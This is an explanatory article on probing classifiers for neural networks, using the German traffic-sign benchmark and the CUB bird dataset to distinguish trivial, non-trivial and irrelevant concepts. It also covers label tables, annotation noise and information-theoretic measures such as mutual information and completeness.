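# Trivial and non-trivial concepts in probing classifiers: when a detectable feature does not settle the output class

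## What a concept probe measures, and what makes a concept trivial

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that predicts some property of an input, such as the colour of a road sign or the tense of a sentence, from the internal activity of a larger neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what a network represents as it computes its answer. Probes need little compute and are widely used, but their results are easy to overinterpret, because a probe can find a property that has little or nothing to do with the network's answer.

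An image classifier is a neural network that processes pixel values through a series of steps called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, which are its activations for that input. The last layer produces a score for each possible category, and the category with the highest score is the output class. The output class can differ from the true label, which is the category the image actually belongs to.

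A concept is a property that a human has defined and that an input either has or lacks. Colours, shapes and the presence of a character are low-level concepts, the simple features that make up classes. On the usual account, a network detects colours and textures in its first layers and more abstract things in later ones. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022) describes this account and then criticises the methods behind it. A layer's activations are unlabelled numbers, and if the network represents blue at all, it may do so through a pattern spread over hundreds of them. A probe is a way of looking for that pattern.

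### One probe, step by step

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a collection of photographs of 43 types of road sign. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) trained a fairly small network to name the sign in each photograph, with about 98% accuracy on the test images. They based their list of concepts on the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals, which describes signs by their shape, background colour, border, bars and symbols. A stop sign, for example, is an octagon with a red background and the word "STOP" in white. They then labelled 200 training images and 60 test images of each sign type by hand (8,600 and 2,580 images in total).

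Suppose the concept is "blue". The experimenter runs labelled images through the trained network and records the activations at one layer. For an image *x*, these activations are a list of numbers, written *h*(*x*). The network stays frozen, so training the probe does not change it.

Each recorded list then gets a concept label *c*, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The label depends on how the concept is defined. In the published labels, "Blue" covers 2,138 of the 8,600 training images, but only eight of the 43 signs have a blue background, and those eight supply only 1,600 images. The other 538 images presumably show blue somewhere else, perhaps in a patch of sky. For questions about road signs, it is more useful to count a sign as blue only if the sign's own background is blue.

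Next comes the probe. The simplest common choice is logistic regression:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies every activation by its own weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. The outcome is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and anything above one half counts as a "yes". The weights *w* and the constant *b* are all that the probe has to learn. Training picks the values that make the cross-entropy loss over the *N* training images as small as possible:

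$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[c_i \log \hat{p}(x_i) + (1-c_i)\log\big(1-\hat{p}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

For any one image, only one of the two terms counts, since *c* is either 1 or 0. If the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that the sign is blue, the image adds about 0.11 to the sum when the sign is blue and about 2.3 when it is not. Because confident mistakes add so much more to the sum, fitting steers the probe away from them.

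The last step is to test the probe on images it was not trained on. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained most of their probes on 500 images, half with the concept and half without, and tested the traffic-sign probes on 200 new images with the same even split. They repeated this five times with different samples and averaged the results. Random guessing scores about 50% on an even split, so a probe must at least beat that, though stricter baselines also matter.

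The same method applies to text almost unchanged. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) pairs sentences where a concept is present with sentences where it is absent, feeds them to a language model, and trains and tests a probe on the resulting activations.

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a high score means only that the property can be decoded from the activations. A low score is harder to interpret, because either the information is missing or the probe is too simple to extract it. A logistic regression can only draw a flat boundary through the space of activations, with the concept on one side and its absence on the other. If the network stores the concept in a way that a flat boundary can't separate, this probe will miss it.

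### From classes to concepts

In the first probes of this kind, Alain and Bengio (2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*) attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image network and trained it to predict the same classes as the network, rather than features such as colour or shape. For *D* classes, the probe was softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where softmax turns *D* scores into *D* probabilities that sum to one. Logistic regression is the case of two classes. They compared the probes to thermometers, placed at many points to take readings without disturbing what they measure. They also noted that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

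On ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, a linear probe on the raw input got 99% of the validation images wrong. A probe after the last block got 31% wrong, and the error fell almost continuously in between. A layer can't add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so Alain and Bengio explained the improvement as a change in the form of the information, while its amount stays the same or shrinks. They illustrated this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the picture's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the danger in time to escape. A linear probe's score therefore measures how accessible information is at a given layer, rather than whether the layer contains it in any form.

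Alain and Bengio briefly noted that one could probe for labels other than the network's classes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed a method for doing so in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To probe for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, records the network's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept need not be one of the network's classes. Some of their experiments used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine.

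*Probing the Probes* (2025) describes this second step as a generalisation of the first, with human-understandable concepts in place of output classes. That history is a little too simple, because *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also credits work from 2015 and 2016 by Köhn, by Gupta and colleagues and by Ettinger and colleagues. Usage also varies. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) reserve "probing" for classifiers with many possible answers, often linguistic ones, and treat the yes-or-no classifiers of Kim and colleagues as a separate family. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call the yes-or-no classifiers probes too, which is more convenient.

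Once probes targeted concepts such as "striped" or "blue" instead of classes, researchers had to ask what the target revealed about the class.

### Trivial, non-trivial and irrelevant concepts

A concept is trivial if its presence determines, or very nearly determines, the output class. "Octagonal" is trivial for the traffic-sign network because only the stop sign has eight sides. Of the 8,600 labelled training images, 200 are octagonal, which is the number in one class. The definition includes "very nearly" because the network makes mistakes. Every octagonal sign in this collection is a stop sign, but the network is right about 98% of the time and may occasionally misclassify one.

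A concept is non-trivial if a probe can detect it but its presence leaves the output class uncertain. "Blue" is non-trivial because a blue sign may mean any of eight orders, such as turn right, keep left or go round a roundabout. The table compares four concepts.

| Concept | Training images showing it (of 8,600) | Sign types that show it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagonal shape | 200 | 1 | Trivial |
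| The number 80 | 348 | 2 | Non-trivial |
| Blue ground | 1,600 | 8 | Non-trivial |
| A visible pole | 3,413 | at least 18 | Non-trivial, perhaps irrelevant |

The number 70 is enough to identify a speed sign in the collection, but the number 80 only narrows the choice to two, because one sign imposes that limit and another lifts it.

A concept can be informative even when it leaves the class uncertain. Someone guessing the type of an unseen sign, with all 43 types equally common, will be right one time in 43. If told that the sign is blue, the same person can rule out 35 types and will be right one time in eight. Information theory can measure this gain exactly.

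At the far end lies the irrelevant concept, which is statistically independent of the class. Formally, for every class *y*,

$$P(y \mid \text{concept present}) = P(y)$$

so that learning of the concept leaves all the odds where they were. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues added "pole", meaning the post a sign stands on, as a concept of this sort: none of the convention's descriptions involve it. Whether it is strictly independent of the class is another question. Some kinds of sign may stand on a visible post more often than others, or photographers may have framed them differently, and then "pole" would shift the odds a little after all. A definition can't rule that out. It takes a count of the labels, class by class.

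A concept is trivial if its presence settles the output class, but its absence may not settle it. A sign that is not octagonal could still be any of 42 types. The class can also determine a concept that doesn't determine the class. Knowing which of the 43 signs is in the picture is enough to tell whether its background is blue, but several signs are blue. For "pole", the inference is poor in both directions. This matters when judging a probe's accuracy, because "blue" could be predicted correctly from the class.

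Whether a concept is trivial also depends on the network's output classes. "Blue" would be trivial for a network whose only task was to separate blue signs from the rest. Another dataset in *On the Performance of Concept Probing* consists of synthetic pictures of trains, and its rules make every passenger train a "type B" train. "Passenger train" is therefore a trivial concept for a network trained to spot type B, but not necessarily for one trained on the same pictures to spot type A.

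A concept is trivial if its presence is enough to determine the class, regardless of how hard the concept is to detect. The word "STOP" is trivial in this sense, although the annotators marked it as present in only 196 of the 200 stop-sign images, presumably because it was illegible in the other four. A blue background may be easier to detect because it fills most of the sign, but it is non-trivial because it leaves eight possible classes.

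"Trivial" and "non-trivial" are working labels, not standard terms, and related terms in the literature draw slightly different distinctions. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call a concept relevant if knowing about it can, in some circumstance, allow an inference about the class. Their example is the yellow belly of a bird, the hooded warbler. Both "octagonal" and "blue" are relevant by that definition, so it does not distinguish concepts that settle the class from other relevant concepts. *FaCT* (2025), which explains image classifiers through concepts, comes closer. It grades concepts by how widely they are spread across class labels, from those that occur with a single class to shared ones such as "fur" and "animal eyes". Its example of a class-specific concept, "fox head", belongs to two classes and so would barely count as non-trivial here. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* uses the word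 "non-trivial", but for inferential relations between concepts.

### Detectable, informative, used

A probe experiment invites three questions that are easy to run together.

Detectability is how well a probe can tell from a layer's activations whether a concept is present. If a probe for "blue" labels 190 of 200 new images correctly, blue is highly detectable at that layer.

Informativeness is how much knowing the concept reduces uncertainty about the class. For example, knowing that a sign is blue narrows the possible classes from 43 to eight. Informativeness is a property of the data, and one can calculate it from the labels without training a probe.

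A network uses a concept if its output depends causally on its internal representation of that concept. Kim and colleagues tested for this by taking the direction in activation space that their probe had found for "striped" and using a derivative to calculate whether a small push along it would raise the network's score for "zebra". Causal tests have their own pitfalls, but this one measures how sensitive the output is to the concept's direction, which a probe's accuracy does not. Lee and colleagues warn that the network need not rely on the features a probe detects, because the probe is trained separately and may have found only a correlation.

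In the stop-sign example, "octagonal" is as informative about the class as a concept can be, but a network could recognise stop signs by their lettering alone, without using the outline. A probe for "octagonal" in one of its late layers might still score close to 100%, because the octagonal images and the stop-sign images are the same 200 images, so a probe that detected only the class would give the same answers.

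## Choosing the concepts to probe

Before training any probe, an experimenter can find out that the octagonal images are exactly the stop-sign images by counting the labels and putting the results in a concept-by-class table. The table has a row for each class and a column for each candidate concept, and each cell gives the share of that class's images that show the concept. The classes are the true labels, which nearly match the output classes of a network that is right 98% of the time.

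### Filling in the table

The table below covers six concepts in the traffic-sign collection. Of the 43 sign types, those with identical entries share a row. A 1 means every sign of that type has the property by design, and a 0 means none does.

| Sign types | Octagonal | Diamond | Inverted triangle | Triangular | Circular | Blue ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (1 type) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
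| Priority road (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Danger warnings (15) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue orders, such as "keep left" (8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other round signs, such as speed limits (17) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues translated the 1968 convention into an ontology, which is a list of concepts connected by rules in formal logic. The ontology has five shapes (triangular, circular, rectangular, octagonal and diamond) but no inverted triangle. The published labels therefore group the yield sign with the 15 danger warnings, so anyone who wants to probe for inverted triangles has to label them first.

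Each type contributes 200 labelled training images, so we can use the table to predict how many images show each concept. The predicted and published counts are both 200 for octagons, 200 and 202 for diamonds, 3,200 and 3,313 for triangles, and 5,000 and 5,058 for circles. The small surpluses probably come from a second sign at the edge of the picture. A surplus as large as the one for "Blue" suggests that the labels cover something wider than the property in the table.

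Class names are a poor basis for the entries. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, made a table for another traffic-sign collection by applying rules to the sign names. They had to correct 728 of its 2,000 entries after comparing it with sample images. Official pictograms can mislead too. Johns (2025), in *GTSRB Visual Key*, shows one for each of the 43 types and warns that real signs may differ in shape or colour.

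### Necessary and sufficient concepts

A concept is sufficient for a class if every image that shows it belongs to that class, and necessary if every image of that class shows it. If only one cell in a concept's column is above zero, the concept is sufficient for that cell's class. The concept is necessary for any class whose cell equals 1.

| Concept | Sufficient for | Necessary for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
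| Octagonal | Stop | Stop | Both, so trivial |
| Diamond | Priority road | Priority road | Both, so trivial |
| Inverted triangle | Yield | Yield | Both, so trivial |
| Triangular | No class | 16 types | Partly informative |
| Circular | No class | 25 types | Partly informative |
| Blue ground | No class | 8 types | Partly informative |
| Visible pole | No class | No class | Independent, if the shares are equal across types |

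A concept can be sufficient for an output class without being necessary for it. In the synthetic train pictures, all passenger trains are type B, but so are long freight trains.

Whether a concept is necessary for a sign depends only on that sign's definition, but whether it is sufficient also depends on every other class in the collection. For example, German roads also have a diamond-shaped sign for the end of a priority road, which this collection leaves out. Adding it would leave "diamond" necessary for the priority-road sign but no longer sufficient.

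Several concepts may together determine the class even if none of them does so alone. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann (2024) describes the 120 speed limit sign by its round shape, red border, white main colour and the digits 0, 1 and 2. Other signs in the German collection share each of these features, but only the 120 sign has both a 1 and a 2.

### What presence and absence can rule out

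A blue background is necessary for a sign to mean "keep left", so a sign without one must mean something else. A sign with a blue background could mean "keep left" or any of seven other things. The absence of a necessary concept therefore rules out the class, but its presence does not confirm it. A sufficient concept, such as "passenger train" for type B, confirms the class when present but does not rule it out when absent.

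A probe for a necessary concept is therefore more useful for catching errors than for confirming answers. If the network outputs "keep left" for an image in which a reliable probe detects no blue ground, either the network or the probe is wrong. If the probe does detect blue, the answer could still be wrong, because seven other classes of sign also have a blue ground.

The table describes relations in the data, which a network may not have learned. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) devised a way to check whether it has. Besides "necessary" and "sufficient", they define two negative relations. A concept is "negative necessary" for a class if the two never occur together, and "negative sufficient" if every image contains the concept, belongs to the class, or both.

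To test whether their method could recover such relations, they built a dataset that contained them. They took photographs of dogs and cats and wrote a word on each in white, at a random angle and size. The word always matched the animal in one version of the dataset and was chosen at random in the other. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, on each version. When the captions match, the caption "dog" is both necessary and sufficient for the class dog, and the caption "cat" is both negative necessary and negative sufficient for that class.

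For each test image they compared two numbers. *T* is the probability that the network gives to the class, and *C* is the probability that a separate concept classifier, working from one layer's activations, gives to the caption. An image with a high *T* and a low *C* is a counterexample to the claim that the caption is necessary. They slid a threshold *t* from 0 to 1 and computed

$$P(t)=\Pr(C>1-t \mid T>t), \qquad R(t)=\Pr(T<t \mid C<1-t), \qquad \text{score}=\int_0^1 \frac{2\,P(t)\,R(t)}{P(t)+R(t)}\,dt$$

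Here *P* is the share of images assigned to the class that also have the concept, and *R* is the share of images without the concept that are not assigned to the class. The score is 1 if there are no counterexamples at any threshold, and 0.5 if *T* and *C* are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili found that the caption "dog" scored 0.98 as a necessary condition for the class dog in a late layer of the network trained on matching captions. They found no tangible relationship between the caption and the class in the network trained on random captions.

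At the third layer, the result depended on the concept classifier. *Cause and Effect* used a classifier that had the same structure as the network from that layer onward and started from the network's weights. For the caption "cat" and the class dog, it gave scores of 0.78 for negative necessary and 0.89 for negative sufficient. A linear classifier gave nearly the same score for all four relations, so the ones built into the data did not stand out. The paper attributes this to early layers holding mostly low-level features. The third layer presumably contains the strokes of the word "cat" in many positions and angles, and a single weighted sum of activations can't combine them into a word. The later layers can, and so can a classifier with the same structure. A concept may therefore be a sensible choice even if a linear probe fails to detect it in an early layer.

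The neutral score of 0.5 assumes evenly spread probabilities, but real classifiers often give values close to 0 or 1. Suppose a concept is present in 90% of images and an unrelated class covers 10% of them. If both classifiers always output 0 or 1, *P* and *R* are both 0.9, and the concept scores 0.9 as a "necessary" condition for that class. Scores for common concepts and rare classes therefore need to be compared with the score expected by chance.

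Despite the paper's title, the scores also measure which predictions occur together rather than cause and effect. One test comes closer to measuring causation because it used all four combinations of animal and caption. The caption "cat" still scored 0.96 as negative necessary for the class dog, so the network evidently followed the caption even when the picture showed the other animal. On the same images, a derivative like the one Kim and colleagues used was always positive, which wrongly suggested that the caption "cat" made the answer "dog" more likely.

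### What each kind of concept is good for

A trivial concept is a good first test of the pipeline. A network that classifies 98% of signs correctly must separate stop signs from the rest somewhere near its output, so a probe for "octagonal" on a late layer should score close to 100%. If it doesn't, the experimenter has probably matched activations to the wrong labels or made a similar mistake. A high score may show only that the layer encodes the class, which was already clear from the network's accuracy.

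A non-trivial concept can show more, but only if it varies within a class. "Blue ground" does not, because every cell in its column is 0 or 1. A probe could therefore score perfectly just by recognising the eight blue types. The same is true of all six concepts in the first table. To learn something beyond the class, the experimenter needs a concept with some cells between 0 and 1, such as a visible pole or a visible yellow belly, which is hidden when the bird has its back to the camera. The best comparison is between images of the same class. If a probe can separate stop signs with a visible pole from stop signs without one, it can't be relying on the class, which is the same for every image.

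An irrelevant concept serves as a negative control because it shows roughly how well a probe detects a property that the network doesn't need for its task. An experimenter can contrive one, such as whether a chess position has five pawns on dark squares. A proper control should be present in roughly the same share of examples in every output class. For example, 3,413 of the 8,600 training images show a pole, so for a pole to be a proper control, the share should be about 0.40 for each sign type.

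That count matters because a concept can be logically irrelevant to a class and still correlate with it in the data. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, defined relevance formally. A concept is relevant to a class if some set of facts about an input proves the class only once the concept is added, and adding it causes no contradiction. They then tried to extract 11 concepts from each of three networks that classify trains.

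Relevant concepts typically gave the highest accuracies, and "open-roof car", which is relevant to none of the three networks, could not be extracted from any of them. But most type C trains in the pictures happened to be long, so the network for type C had learned "long train" even though the rules make it irrelevant to type C. "Long train" would therefore have been a poor negative control for that network, although the rules alone suggest it would be suitable. "Long wagon" is relevant to type B but was harder to extract, which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute to redundancy, since the network had already learned "long train" and "passenger train".

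### How the choice goes wrong

Annotation is often noisy. CUB, a popular dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, is labelled for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) points out that each label came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and that one worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled samples for 11 of the attributes and found 18.2% of the labels wrong. In 93.4% of those errors, the original label marked an attribute as present when the picture did not show it. For "blue belly", 130 of the 271 positive labels were wrong. Such errors lower a probe's accuracy and can also change what the concept means. If annotators mark what a species is known for instead of what they can see, the label becomes more closely tied to the class.

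Majority voting, the usual way to reduce label noise, makes it harder to tell whether a probe detects an attribute or only the species. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. They then kept only attributes that applied to at least ten species, which left 112. None of these is trivial, because each leaves at least ten species possible. Yet all birds of a species now have the same labels, so a probe that recognised only the species could get all 112 right. The vote was reasonable for training networks that predict concepts first and then the class from them, but it removes the variation within species that could show a probe detects more than the class. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) calls the voted labels "by-class" and the original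 ones "by-instance", and anyone who uses CUB for probing should check which version they have.

Ngo and colleagues found that models trained on copied labels can misidentify parts that appear in new combinations. They used computer-generated birds in 50 classes, each with a different combination of five parts, and held out ten classes that combined familiar parts in new ways. A model trained on class-level labels identified the parts with 94% to 99% accuracy on the classes it had seen, but its accuracy for tails fell to 26% on the new combinations. Models given only a crop around each part stayed at 98% or better. The first model had apparently been predicting the tail partly from the rest of the bird. Many errors remained after Ngo and colleagues retrained the model on visible parts alone, so copied labels were not the only cause. These models learned the concepts during their own training,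 so the figures don't apply to probes on a frozen network, but a probe trained on copied labels could use the same shortcut.

Some candidate concepts are just another name for the class. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues labelled 41 concepts, including eight with codes such as "D1a1" and "D3". Each of the eight has exactly 200 positive training images, because each is the convention's code for one of the blue signs. None was among the ten concepts they later probed. A near-synonym for a class can also sound like a description, such as "red octagon with white letters", but it is easy to spot in the table because only one cell in its column is above zero.

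Other concepts are harder to learn than the class they are meant to explain. The explanation that a network recognises a bathroom by finding a toilet and a bathtub is plausible only if toilets and bathtubs are easier to detect than bathrooms. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether concepts are easier to learn than classes, using logistic regressions on the activations of a standard image network. They measured learnability by normalised average precision, which reflects how consistently a classifier ranks images with a concept above images without it, adjusted so that rare and common concepts are comparable.

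The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a large collection of labelled objects, parts and textures, and 37.5% for the 365 types of scene that researchers use those concepts to explain. The gap was wider for CUB, where the median was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. One existing method used the concepts below to explain "bathroom", which scored 43.3%.

| Concept used to explain "bathroom" (43.3%) | Learnability |
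|---|---|
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

Some explanations did better. The concept "cow" scored 63.7%, while the scene "pasture", which it helped to explain, scored only 19.2%. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the concepts, because the scene scores came from a network trained end to end on scenes, while the concept classifiers were linear and used frozen activations. Still, a probe for "bathtub" that barely works is poor evidence that the network recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs, and one that works moderately well may be detecting the bathroom rather than the bathtub.

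The direction found for a concept can also depend on the pictures used to train the classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers for the same 32 concepts on two different image collections. The classifiers worked well on both, but the two directions they found for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. They suspect this is because the collections differ, such as in how often dogs appear (12% of images in one and 0.5% in the other). They advise using pictures similar to those the network was trained on.

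### A selection procedure

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a probe can find only concepts that someone has already thought to look for, so the list of concepts is worth drawing up carefully.

1. Define each concept so that two people looking at the same picture would agree on the label, and decide what to do when the property is hidden.
2. Draw an equal number of pictures from every class, from data similar to the network's training data. Label each picture by what it shows, and never fill in a label from the class name. With 60 pictures per class, a true share of 40% will usually come out somewhere between 28% and 52%, so use more if small differences matter.
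3. Enter the shares in the table and read down each column. A single cell above zero means that the concept is trivial. If several cells are above zero but every cell is 0 or 1, the concept is non-trivial but the class still determines it. Cells in between mean that the concept varies within a class, and roughly equal cells make it a candidate for a negative control.
4. Pick one trivial concept to test the pipeline and one irrelevant concept as a control. Spend the rest of the labelling budget on concepts that vary within a class.
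5. Before using a concept to explain a class, compare how well a classifier can learn each of them, and drop the concept if it is the harder of the two.
6. Settle the list before training the first probe, and keep it short if people will have to read the results. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when the list had eight entries, and 57% when it had 32.

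## Measuring how much a concept says about the class

The concept-by-class table lists "triangular", "circular" and "blue ground" as "partly informative", although a blue ground leaves eight possible signs and a circular shape leaves 25. A few formulas from probability and information theory measure such differences. They do not all rank concepts in the same order, so an experimenter has to choose the one that fits the question.

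The examples assume that the 43 sign types are equally frequent, as they are in the hand-labelled images, and that a sign's design determines whether each concept is present. *Y* is the class, and *C* is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

### What the concept's presence leaves open

The simplest measure is the probability of a class once the concept is known to be present, *P*(*y* | *C* = 1). It is 1 for "stop" given an octagon and 1/8, or 0.125, for "keep right" given a blue ground. Whether 0.125 is a lot depends on how common the sign was to begin with. Lift makes that comparison:

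$$\text{lift}(y, C) = \frac{P(y \mid C=1)}{P(y)}$$

Each sign type has a prior probability of 1/43, so the octagon has a lift of 43 for "stop" and blue has a lift of about 5.4 for "keep right". A lift of 1 means that the concept leaves the class's probability unchanged, and a lift of 0 means that it rules the class out, as blue does for "stop". Lifts are hard to compare between common and rare classes. If half of all images belonged to one class, even a concept that guaranteed that class would have a lift of only 2.

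Both measures deal with one class at a time. Entropy covers all the classes at once:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. With *n* equally likely classes the entropy is log₂ *n*, so the 43 sign types have an entropy of 5.43 bits. Someone would need between five and six well-chosen yes-or-no questions to identify a sign.

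The same formula, applied to the class probabilities given that the concept is present, gives the remaining entropy, *H*(*Y* | *C* = 1). An octagon leaves one type, so the remaining entropy is 0 bits, while blue leaves eight types, so it is 3 bits. A concept is trivial if this entropy is zero or close to it.

When classes are unequal, a concept's presence can increase the entropy of the class. If 90% of images show class A and 10% show class B, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If a concept appears in every B image and in one of every nine A images, half the images containing it are A and half are B, so the entropy among them is 1 bit. Finding the concept makes the class harder to guess, although its absence proves that the class is A.

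### What the concept contributes on average

An octagon settles the class, but only one image in 43 shows one. In the other 42 cases the experimenter learns that the sign is not a stop sign, which is very little. Mutual information takes both outcomes into account. It is the class entropy minus the average entropy left after checking the concept:

$$I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C), \qquad H(Y \mid C) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,H(Y \mid C=c)$$

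For "octagonal", the average remaining entropy is (1/43) × 0 + (42/43) × 5.392 = 5.267 bits, so the mutual information is 5.426 − 5.267 = 0.159 bits. For "blue", the average remaining entropy is (8/43) × 3 + (35/43) × 5.129 = 4.733 bits, so the mutual information is 0.693 bits. Mutual information is also the average of log₂ lift over all combinations of class and concept value, and it is never negative.

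| Concept | Sign types | Bits left when present | Bits left when absent | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octagonal | 1 | 0 | 5.39 | 0.16 |
| The number 80 | 2 | 1 | 5.36 | 0.27 |
| Blue ground | 8 | 3 | 5.13 | 0.69 |
| Triangular | 16 | 4 | 4.75 | 0.95 |
| Circular | 25 | 4.64 | 4.17 | 0.98 |

Of the five concepts, those that leave the class most uncertain when present carry the most information about it on average. In a guessing game, "Is it round?" would be the best first question and "Is it octagonal?" the worst. A yes-or-no concept can carry at most 1 bit, and it reaches that limit only if exactly half of the images have it.

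Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the target gives the uncertainty coefficient, also known as Theil's U:

$$U(Y \mid C) = \frac{I(Y;C)}{H(Y)}$$

*Discovering Reliable Approximate Functional Dependencies* (Mandros, Boley and Vreeken, 2017) calls this coefficient the fraction of information. It is 0 if the concept and the class are independent and 1 if the concept determines the class. For the 43-way class, the coefficient is 0.03 for "octagonal" and 0.13 for "blue". If the concept is the target instead, the coefficient is 1 for every row of the table, because the sign type determines all five concepts.

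### One class as the target

The order changes again if the question is about a single class. The target "Is this a stop sign?" has an entropy of only 0.159 bits because the answer is nearly always no. Knowing whether the sign is octagonal removes all of that entropy, so the coefficient for "octagonal" is 1.

The question "Is this a keep-right sign?" has the same entropy, 0.159 bits. If the sign is not blue, the answer is no. The sign is blue in 8 cases out of 43, and the chance that it is a keep-right sign is then one in eight, which gives an entropy of 0.544 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.101 bits, so knowing whether the sign is blue removes 0.058 of the 0.159 bits, a coefficient of about 0.37. Blue also has a coefficient of 0.04 for "stop", because a blue sign cannot be a stop sign.

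| Question | Measure | Octagonal | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is this class once the concept is present? | *P*(*y* given *C* = 1) | 1 (stop) | 0.125 (keep right) |
| How many times likelier than before? | Lift | 43 (stop) | 5.4 (keep right) |
| How uncertain is the class once the concept is present? | Entropy left | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| How much does checking the concept reveal on average? | Mutual information | 0.16 bits | 0.69 bits |
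| What share of the uncertainty about all 43 classes does it remove? | Uncertainty coefficient | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| What share of the uncertainty about one class does it remove? | Uncertainty coefficient | 1 (stop) | 0.37 (keep right) |

The entropy left in the class when a concept is present is the right measure of whether the concept is trivial. The coefficient for a single class is too strict, because it reaches 1 only if the concept's absence is as conclusive as its presence. Every passenger train is type B, but so are long freight trains, so the coefficient between "passenger train" and type B is below 1. Mutual information suits other tasks, such as choosing a few concepts that together narrow down the class.

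### Concepts that are informative only together

Suppose a staircase has a light switch at each end, and the lamp is on if exactly one switch is up. A network has to output "on" or "off" from a picture of the switches alone. All four combinations of switch positions are equally common.

| Upstairs switch up | Downstairs switch up | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off |
| 0 | 1 | On |
| 1 | 0 | On |
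| 1 | 1 | Off |

The lamp is on in one of the two rows where the upstairs switch is up, and in one of the two rows where it is down. The upstairs switch alone therefore carries 0 bits about the lamp, and so does the downstairs switch, but together they carry 1 bit and settle the class. This relation is called exclusive-or, and a network that checks whether two strings match solves a problem of the same kind.

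Joint information adds up in steps:

$$I(Y; C_1, C_2) = I(Y;C_1) + I(Y;C_2 \mid C_1)$$

Here the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit, because the downstairs switch becomes decisive once the upstairs one is known.

Each switch is an irrelevant concept by the definition used so far, yet no network could do this task without both. Equal shares in the concept-by-class table therefore don't guarantee that a concept is a safe negative control. The experimenter should also check it in combination with other concepts that the task might involve. The exact zero also depends on the mix of pictures. If the downstairs switch were up in 90% of them, independently of the upstairs one, the upstairs switch alone would carry 0.53 bits about the class.

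Concepts can also overlap. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) uses the rule that a red, octagonal sign is a stop sign. Among the 43 German sign types, a red background leaves two candidates, "stop" and "no entry", but knowing the colour adds nothing once the sign is known to be octagonal. Adding up the information of single concepts would count such overlaps twice. For the six shape and colour concepts in the first table of the previous section, the sum is 3.10 bits. Together, however, they sort the 43 types into only six groups, and their joint information is 1.89 bits.

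### Completeness of a set of concepts

How close does a set of concepts come to accounting for everything a network does? Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this, which they call completeness. Their concepts are directions in activation space, found automatically rather than from human labels. The method scores each part of an input by how far its activations point along each direction and sets low scores to zero. A small trained network *g* then converts the scores *v*(*x*) back into activations, and the remaining layers of the original network, *h*, turn those into a class:

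$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max h(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max f(x)\big] - a_r}$$

The numerator is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone, minus the accuracy of random guessing, *a*ᵣ. The denominator is the accuracy of the full network *f*, minus *a*ᵣ. A score of 1 means the concepts alone are enough to match the network's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

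One of their tests used a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Four discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, that corresponds to an accuracy of almost 89%.

Yeh and colleagues motivate the score with an exclusive-or of *m* concepts, where any *m* − 1 of them have a completeness of 0 and all *m* together have a completeness of 1. They divide the credit using Shapley values from game theory, which average what a concept adds to the score over every order in which the concepts could join the set. Each light switch would get a score of one half, although either one alone has a completeness of 0.

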